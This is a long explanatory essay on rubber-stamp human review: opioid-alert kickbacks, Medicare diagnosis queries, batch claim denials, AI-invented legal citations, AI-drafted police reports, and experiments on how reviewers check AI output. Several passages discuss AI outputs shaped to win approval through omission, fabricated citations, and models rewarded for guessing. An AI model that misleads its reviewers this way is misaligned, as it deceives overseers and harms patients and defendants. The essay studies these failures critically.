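Practice Fusion supplied electronic health records to tens of thousands of US healthcare providers, generally for free. Drug companies paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was treating a patient. It sold one of these alerts to an opioid maker, and admitted the details in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). Prosecutors did not name the buyer, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

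Doctors had become more cautious about opioids and were prescribing lower doses, but the opioid maker wanted them to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which act for longer than ordinary ones and carry a greater risk of overdose. Practice Fusion estimated that an alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The maker agreed to pay about $960,000. The contract still stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the maker's products.

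The system went live in July 2016 and had three alerts. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third displayed an instruction to make a follow-up plan and a menu of nine options. The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal options alongside physical therapy, milder painkillers and referral to a specialist.

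The drug maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. Its director of e-marketing reviewed drafts and, with a Practice Fusion sales executive, proposed changes that would make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016 the director asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting this to prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. Five days after that request, the sales executive sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change. Neither of these two employees had experience treating pain.

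The alert steered doctors largely through what it left out. While the companies were designing it, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines that recommended other treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guidelines but left them out of the alert. They took most of the menu from a medical journal article, added opioids, and ignored the article's warnings about addiction and its list of screening tools. The companies had earlier discussed an alert to identify patients at risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it.

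The menu left out the fact that extended-release opioids were meant for severe pain that other treatments could not control. A doctor could have read it carefully without finding a false statement, and it was in alphabetical order, so opioids didn't come first. The reviewer in the persuasion model knows how the sender chooses what to reveal, but the companies planned this alert as an unbranded message, which made the sponsor's interest harder to see.

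By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 providers. By the spring of 2019, it had appeared more than 230 million times. Providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors who see more patients in pain would probably receive more alerts and prescribe more opioids. The evidence of intent is much stronger. One Practice Fusion employee noted that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

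In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, the Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Over $26 million of this settled the criminal case, and about $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered payments from other drug companies and false statements about what the software could do. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but deferred the prosecution. The department said this was the first criminal action against a supplier of electronic health records.

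This is a clear case of deliberate steering, in which people shape outputs to win a particular decision from the reviewer. It differs from selection by training because people wrote the alert, and there is no sign that software adjusted it based on doctors' responses. But the companies tracked prescriptions and planned to report whether the alert was changing them. An AI system that chose its own wording could use the same figures as a reward.

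The crime was taking money to recommend products that federal health programmes pay for. Kickback law would not apply in the same way to a company that designed a misleading menu only to increase its own revenue.

### Diagnoses that doctors added after the visit

Kaiser Permanente did not need an outside sponsor, because its insurance plans work closely with its own groups of doctors. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each patient, with more for sicker patients. A diagnosis from an outpatient visit counts towards this payment only if a doctor has documented it and it required or affected the patient's care at a face-to-face visit. The doctor's entry in the record is therefore a required sign-off, and the insurer earns more when the doctor makes it.

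In January 2026 Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims that they had abused this system, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement included no finding of liability. According to the Associated Press' *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud* (2026), Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing and described the case as a dispute about how to interpret Medicare's documentation requirements. Kaiser had earlier said it was confident that it complied with the rules (Kaiser Permanente, 2022). The details below are the government's allegations in the Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022), and no court has tested them at trial.

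According to the complaint, Kaiser used software to search patients' records for key words, laboratory results and medicines that suggested a diagnosis worth extra money. Some of the software used natural language processing to interpret doctors' notes, and human reviewers read other records. Kaiser then sent the doctor a "query" about the possible diagnosis, often months after the visit, and the doctor could add it to the old record. Between 2009 and 2018, doctors allegedly added about half a million diagnoses this way, which brought in around $1 billion.

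In Colorado in 2014, one Kaiser programme sent 10,900 queries and obtained 9,432 additions, an acceptance rate of about 87%. The doctor who ran it wrote that colleagues should spend no more than a minute on each query. Many of the patients may well have had the conditions, so the more telling allegations are about how Kaiser got doctors to agree.

Professional standards for such queries prohibit leading questions, but many of Kaiser's queries named the diagnosis and asked the doctor to add it. Kaiser staff allegedly wrote in internal messages that fewer diagnoses would go into the records without such direct wording. Kaiser also made it easier to agree than to refuse. A doctor who agreed could enter a short code that inserted a ready-made statement, one version of which said that the doctor recalled the visit. In Northern California, a doctor who refused had to justify the decision in writing,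 and other staff who had never seen the patient then reviewed the refusal.

Kaiser allegedly also reduced the work that followed an approval. One diagnosis it wanted doctors to make was atherosclerosis of the aorta, a hardening of the body's main artery. Doctors in Northern California worried about the diagnosis because each diagnosed patient automatically entered a programme to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which meant more follow-up. Kaiser ended the automatic enrolment and kept pressing for the diagnosis, which it estimated was worth $40 million a year to the region. If that account is right, Kaiser gave doctors one less reason to refuse by cutting care that might have helped patients who really had the condition.

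The complaint also describes something close to selection for approval. In Colorado, managers ranked record searchers by speed and by how effectively they got diagnoses added. A national working group shared algorithms that worked well and their financial returns. Keeping the methods that produced the most additions would favour persuasive suggestions as well as accurate ones.

Some of the alleged errors were easy to see. After receiving a query, one doctor added a breathing disorder that affects obese people to the record of a patient who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds. Others were harder to see because of how the query forms were written. On some forms, doctors had to confirm only that the patient had the condition, but Medicare also required that it had mattered to the patient's care at the visit. A doctor could correctly confirm from an X-ray that the aorta was hardened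 and still approve a diagnosis that did not meet Medicare's requirements.

The number of additions that were false approvals therefore depends partly on the rule that Kaiser disputes. But if the allegations about wording and refusals are true, Kaiser shaped its suggestions to win approval and pressured the people who gave it. Another insurer, Cigna, paid $172 million in 2023 to resolve similar claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026).

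### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna's doctors seem to have needed much less persuasion when reviewing small medical bills. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular diagnoses. Software compared each claim with the list and sent mismatches to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who could reject them as not medically necessary. Approval here means that the doctor approved the denial.

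California's rules for such reviews call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland requires doctors who review claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. But former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed PxDx denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They spent about 100 hours on work that would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

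Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that PxDx reviews do not prevent care because they happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna disputed the 1.2-second figure and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

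Even by Cigna's account, the doctor mostly had the same codes and policy that the software had already compared. The doctor's review added little if the list was right for every patient, and the doctor would usually have needed a patient's file to find out that it was wrong for that patient. For example, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who examined the medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

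The financial motive came from the cost of a proper review. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial with the usual nurse and doctor review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Suppose a full review costs $300. Denying a $350 claim then saves at most $50, and denying a $250 claim loses money. If the doctor only has to click, denying either claim saves nearly the whole bill. The cost of a proper review had therefore protected patients with small claims, even if a doctor would have ruled against them.

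In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Cigna chose these denials for the money they saved, and there is no sign that it chose them because doctors would find them convincing. A company has little reason to disguise errors from reviewers who will sign almost anything. By ProPublica's account, the doctors' approval had become a formality, while Cigna said they were confirming a narrow question about coverage that did not require the patient's file.

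Appeals revealed little about how many denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for decisions on requests for permission before treatment. That rate can't be applied to PxDx, because the two processes cover different care and patients may be more likely to challenge denials that look wrong.

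The courts have not decided whether PxDx was lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action to proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duties to its health plan members and broke California's unfair competition law. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because the plaintiffs found nothing in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx.

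Two named plaintiffs remained after a third left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

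### What newer state laws add to the signature

California already required a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the relevant field, to make denials based on medical necessity. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software, including AI, may not itself deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Signing a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would be very hard to reconcile with that duty.

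The Act also requires the tool's recommendations to draw on the patient's own clinical information where relevant, and bars them from relying solely on data about groups. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes, and regulators can inspect it. The Act requires much more than a signature, but it sets no minimum time for a doctor's review and no limit on the share of wrong denials that the doctor may approve.

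Texas has barred automated systems since September 2025 from making such denials, even in part, but still allows them to do administrative work. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. An insurer could show that its doctor opened the file, but it is much harder to prove that the doctor's judgement was independent of a recommendation on the same screen.

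State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical claims from their own funds, because federal law governs those plans. Such plans cover most American workers who have insurance through an employer. An insurer that administers both these plans and state-regulated ones may therefore have to carefully review the case of one patient but not of another with the same illness.

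If these laws make doctors read the file, they could also change what insurers want from their software. When doctors signed in bulk, denials didn't have to be convincing. A doctor who must consider each patient's history will work much faster with a language model that summarises the file and drafts the reasons for refusal. An insurer that chose such a tool by how often its doctors signed the drafts would reward summaries that left out the evidence for treatment. No evidence shows that insurers do this now, but they would gain from it, just as Practice Fusion's sponsor gained from what the menu left out.

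California's duty to review outcomes might expose such a tool, depending on which outcomes the insurer counts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 denials are wrong and 5% of those patients appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the insurer will see only five errors and could report that 99.5% of its denials stood. To find the other 95, it would need independent doctors to review the full records for a sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

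## Court filings and police reports drafted by AI

Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, so an insurer's doctor who signs a wrong denial is unlikely to hear of it. A lawyer who signs a brief with mistakes in it is much more likely to hear of them, because the other side pays someone to look for them. A police officer who signs a faulty report is somewhere in between, because a defence lawyer may eventually challenge it, but police and prosecutors may act on it long before then.

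### Why lawyers sign invented citations

An American case citation gives the parties' names, a volume and page in a series of law reports, the court and the year. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and it has been trained on a huge number of citations, so it can produce a complete one for a case that never happened. Lawyers normally take those details as a sign that somebody looked the case up. Because the model wrote the invented case to fit the sentence, it may also suit the argument better than a real case, with its awkward facts, would.

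In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions supplied by ChatGPT, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. They had not searched for the decisions in a legal database, which takes a few minutes. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, they filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel punished them for standing by the fake decisions as well as for citing them. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author.

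*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), so the number of lawyers who signed such filings is much smaller. Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it can't show how many invented citations went unnoticed.

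The count has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, which would come to about 200 at the same pace. He mostly credits better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases. He has also built a citation-checking tool, so he has no commercial reason to play down the problem. But the figures would also fall if lawyers checked more before filing, or if judges stopped mentioning the problem.

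### A large firm's review fails

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm that advises OpenAI, had to correct an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The firm told the court by letter that the motion contained AI hallucinations and that nobody had followed its AI policies in preparing it (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). A separate citation review also missed the AI errors, along with other errors that the firm attributed at least partly to people. An opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the problem.

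Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the training includes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The motion and related documents still needed about 40 corrections, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us' Letter* (2026). One citation had the right company name but the wrong volume, page and year. Others included quotations that were not in the cases. The letter doesn't separate the AI's errors from the human ones, so it is weak evidence about how many of the AI's errors the reviewers missed.

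The letter included an apology to the court and a corrected motion, but no offer of payment. The court later issued a *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, so the firm's clients got the order they needed despite the errors.

Other lawyers have faced heavier consequences. The ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that Gordon Rees, another large firm, voluntarily paid over $55,000 in legal fees after filing invented cases. The judge then declined to sanction the firm but reprimanded the lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, awarded legal fees to the defendants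 and fined the lead lawyer $15,500.

The Oregon fine followed a state court's schedule of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and checking a citation takes two minutes, so each check costs $10. Even if the court is certain to catch an invented citation, a $500 fine makes checking worthwhile only when the citation has more than a 2% chance of being invented. A better model could easily bring the chance below that. But if an invented citation costs the lawyer $50,000 in fees, lost business and damaged reputation, checking is worth the $10 even when only one citation in 5,000 is invented. Severe sanctions can therefore keep lawyers checking as the tools improve, if they expect to be caught.

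### Who checks after the lawyer signs

Lawyers already gain by exposing an opposing lawyer's mistakes, and courts sometimes also make that lawyer pay for the work of finding them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found an attorney's false citations. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction. Some courts now also fault lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's mistakes. Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

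This check requires an opponent. In part of its motion, Sullivan & Cromwell asked for emergency relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side could be heard. A judge might have granted that relief based on citations that no opponent had read. The check is also missing when nobody contests a claim.

Scientific papers offer a rough comparison, since their authors also vouch for references but rarely face an opponent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone did not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This figure can't be compared with Charlotin's 2,334 cases to measure how much better litigation works, because the audit estimates all invented references, while the database counts only cases in which courts caught someone. The audit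 does show how many invented references can survive when authors and editors are the only safeguard.

Opponents and judges are also better at catching some errors than others. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for something it doesn't say will survive a search in a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case, so someone has to read the opinion to catch the error. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law.

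### Did anyone select for invented citations?

There is no evidence that a supplier trained or chose a model because lawyers approved its invented citations. Language models make things up as a by-product of predicting plausible text, even without training on human ratings. Later training may make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, argues that most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up rewarding guesses. This selects models for test scores rather than for lawyers' approval.

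A Connecticut federal judge told lawyers that generative AI "aims to please", according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*. The RLHF experiments make this plausible for chatbots in general, but the judge's remark is not evidence about how lawyers' decisions affect the tools they use.

The shift towards subtler errors may reflect selection for errors that are hard to catch, but it could also happen because suppliers have removed the obvious ones. Suppose 100 briefs contain ten invented cases and ten real cases that are misdescribed. The supplier then connects its model to a database of real cases, which removes nine of the inventions and none of the misdescriptions. Subtle errors rise from half the total to ten in 11, although they are no more numerous or harder to see than before. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a study by Magesh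 and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though those tools are now old. Supporting the selection explanation would require evidence that misdescriptions per brief had risen or that lawyers were catching a smaller share of them.

### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras worn by American police, launched Draft One in April 2024. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer selects the incident's type and severity, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's voice. The officer edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and moves it into the department's records.

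Axon designed the system to work from audio, not video. If an officer smelled alcohol or saw a hand go into a pocket, but nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out. The software therefore inserts bracketed blanks where it detects missing information, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one. This makes the draft slightly harder to approve, which is unusual for a commercial product. But the blanks mark only the gaps the software detects. If it wrongly attributes a bystander's threat to the suspect, the sentence will look complete, with no blank to flag the error.

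Police departments can also switch on a setting that inserts obvious mistakes into drafts, which officers are supposed to find and remove. The setting can expose an officer who signs without reading, but it is a much weaker test of whether an officer who does read would notice a plausible error. An obvious mistake arose naturally when a police department in Heber City, Utah, was testing Draft One and a rival product. A draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Almost anyone who reads that sentence will delete it. In 2024, when the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, announced that it would not accept police narratives written with AI, it described an error that is harder to catch, in which an otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

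A police officer reviewing an AI draft has an advantage over most other reviewers in these cases because they were present at the events described. An Oklahoma City officer told the Associated Press in 2024 that a draft included another officer's mention of a car's colour, which he didn't remember hearing. The detail was on the recording, so the draft may have improved the report. But an officer who signs such a report vouches for a detail the software supplied and, having been there, may later remember it as their own observation.

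### Time saved, and accuracy

In the best study of time saved, *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI-assisted report writing with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, AI assistance had no significant effect on how long officers took to write them. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result. Axon's customers have reported large time savings, but without a randomised comparison.

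The result is some evidence against widespread rubber-stamping in that department, because officers who signed drafts unread should have spent much less time writing. But the officers may have spent the time rewording the drafts rather than checking them for errors, and the trial did not measure accuracy. Axon has reported that evaluators in a blinded comparison rated Draft One's narratives at least as highly as officers' own on qualities such as completeness and coherence. A coherent report can still be wrong about who threw the first punch, and finding that error requires checking the recording.

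### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, did not keep the AI's original text. Once an officer had edited the draft and moved it into the department's records, nobody could tell which words came from the model. The EFF worried that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI, and that neither the defence nor the court could check that claim.

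Axon's product manager for generative AI had already said at a public online discussion that the company did not store the original AI draft because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Axon does log when officers use the tool. It has a fair argument for its position, since police have never had to keep every version of a report typed by hand, and a first draft full of errors that the officer corrected could mislead a jury. However, an AI's draft differs from an officer's own early draft because it records the text the officer was given to sign rather than the officer's thinking.

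California rejected Axon's approach in Senate Bill 524, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers any official police report written wholly or partly with AI. The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI was used. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which partly answers the concern about misleading juries.

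The signature alone would add little to what officers already do, but the retained draft lets an auditor measure how many of the AI's errors they correct before signing. Suppose an auditor compares 200 signed reports with their recordings and finds 25 factual errors. Without the first drafts, the auditor can't tell how many of those errors the officers missed, how many they added, or how many others they fixed. If the drafts contained 40 errors and 22 of them are still in the signed reports, the officers caught 18, or 45%, and introduced three of their own. If the drafts contained 400 errors and the same 22 remain, the officers caught almost 95%. The signed reports are equally accurate in both cases, but the officers in the first case checked their drafts much less effectively.

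California doesn't require this audit, and it takes far longer than looking up a citation because someone has to listen to the recording. Comparing the draft with the signed report is quicker, but as with radiologists' edits, it shows only how much the officer changed.

A defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for false statements in a police report, but many reports never lead to charges. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and a defendant may plead guilty before anyone has compared the report with the footage. An officer who approves a wrong draft is therefore much less likely to be caught than a lawyer who cites an invented case in a contested lawsuit.

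Retained drafts also give a supplier the data it would need to select for approval. Comparing a draft with the final report shows what the officer changed and what the officer let through. The California law stops suppliers from selling police data but lets them use it to improve accuracy and refine their systems. There is no evidence that Axon has trained Draft One on officers' edits. Training on those edits without checking the reports against the recordings would reinforce the errors officers miss, just as training on clinicians' edits would reinforce the errors clinicians miss.

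## Changing what reviewers see, and when they see it

Keeping the AI's first draft, as California now requires of police departments, lets an auditor see later which errors an officer missed. It would be better for the reviewer to catch them before signing. To make approval more informative, designers have proposed showing reviewers the AI's reasons, having them form their own view before they see the AI's, and directing their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong.

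### Showing the AI's reasons

Suppose an AI rates a mammogram as suspicious, and a heatmap over the image shows which parts most influenced the rating. If the heatmap highlights normal tissue, the radiologist has a reason to reject the rating.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the best result for heatmaps, from an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to mislead without looking absurd. When the radiologists saw only the AI's ratings before deciding, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). With heatmaps, they did so in 32 of 180 (17.8%). The rate fell most among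 the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

Pesapane's warning in the article's headline, that AI can make an error "more persuasive", was about confident algorithms. The heatmaps in this experiment made wrong ratings less persuasive.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The radiologists had read every mammogram twice before they saw a heatmap, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. By the raw counts, heatmaps cut the odds of following a wrong rating by about 62%, but the team's adjusted estimate is 44%. The benefit also depends on how the heatmaps were made. If the researchers altered only the ratings, the heatmaps still reflected the model's original assessment and could contradict the false rating beside them. When a real system makes a mistake, though, the same faulty calculation produces both the rating and the heatmap.

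In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps explaining the models' predictions showed that they relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density.

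The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, although the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2 points) includes a useful benefit. With models that were not deliberately biased, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. A hospital that tested only a sound model might therefore conclude that heatmaps help, without learning whether they protect against a bad one.

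Other studies of doctors are closer to Jabbour's result than to Pesapane's. In the mammography pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists who consulted an incorrect suggestion misdiagnosed the case 72% of the time, and errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The participants often looked at the heatmap, so neglect of it doesn't explain the result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

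Heatmaps may also point to the wrong place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, none of which tested whether explanations helped readers. In one benchmark of three heatmap methods, the brightest point fell on the lesion only 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the method. Grad-CAM, which Pesapane's team used in its own experiment, did best.

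Experiments with written explanations more closely match AI drafts. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had participants judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Everyone who had its help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a short argument for each wrong answer in the same style as the arguments for the right ones, which a language model can also do for any answer it gives.

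Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score alone. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people shown an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

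A newer experiment shows that a display can easily persuade people without informing them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a car's photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Participants who saw the two agree still followed the AI more, and those who saw them disagree made no use of the disagreement. Written explanations also led people to follow the AI more often, and accuracy rose.

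That gain in accuracy can occur even when review gets worse. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right 75% of the time, and people follow it in 70% of cases whether or not it is right. They get 60% of cases right. If an explanation leads them to follow it in 80% of cases, again whether or not it is right, they get 65% right, but their false approval rate rises from 70% to 80%. With or without the explanation, their approval gives no indication of whether the AI is right.

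Explanations work better when they give the reviewer something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. Source citations and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on the incorrect ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) contrasts merely fluent explanations with ones that show how human and AI reasoning differ, which can help people judge when to trust themselves. Even a good citation doesn't help a reviewer catch a finding that the draft leaves out, and missed cancers did the most harm in the July mammography experiment that AuntMinnie reported.

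### Judging first

A reviewer who lists the abnormalities on a scan before reading the AI's draft can check the draft against that list and notice an omission, which is harder for a reviewer who reads the draft first. Forming a view without the AI also helps catch other errors, because that view is separate evidence about the case.

Suppose a doctor answering yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they agree on 740, and only 20 of those answers are wrong. If the doctor approved the AI's answer only when it matched their own, they would approve 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

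The doctor and the AI disagree in the other 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of them. A doctor who knows both accuracy rates therefore has a good reason to defer every time, but would then approve everything, so judging first would make no difference. Judging first helps only if disagreements lead to a closer look. They make a useful shortlist because they contain 80 of the AI's 100 errors.

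*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested having people judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of its waveform also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

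Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so every mistake was a false approval. Participants who judged first accepted 48% of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 35%.

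The group that judged first was about as accurate before seeing the AI's answers throughout, so it had not become worse at listening. From the second block on, participants would have done better to ignore the AI. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate and never updated the figure. If it had stayed true and a doctor alone was right 75% of the time, the AI would have been right in about eight of every nine disagreements, so it was reasonable for participants to defer to it. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did, and tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

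The trial is better evidence that judging first can fail to help than that it does harm. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about seven, so that gap alone could be due to chance, although the overall pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). Eighteen of the participants described as physicians were final-year medical students. The blocks always came in the same order, and because of the mismatched pictures, we can't tell how much of the last result came from the AI's errors. A system that is wrong ten times in a row is also a very different problem from one that is wrong once in a hundred cases. The first block, which is closest to ordinary use, contained only one error.

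In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who judged first and then saw an altered AI rating gave up a correct view for the wrong one in 33.9% of cases, barely less than the 36.1% of cases in which they followed the AI when its rating came first. Heatmaps lowered this to 17.2%. The article still suggests that a safer procedure may need radiologists to make an initial reading without AI and record it in writing.

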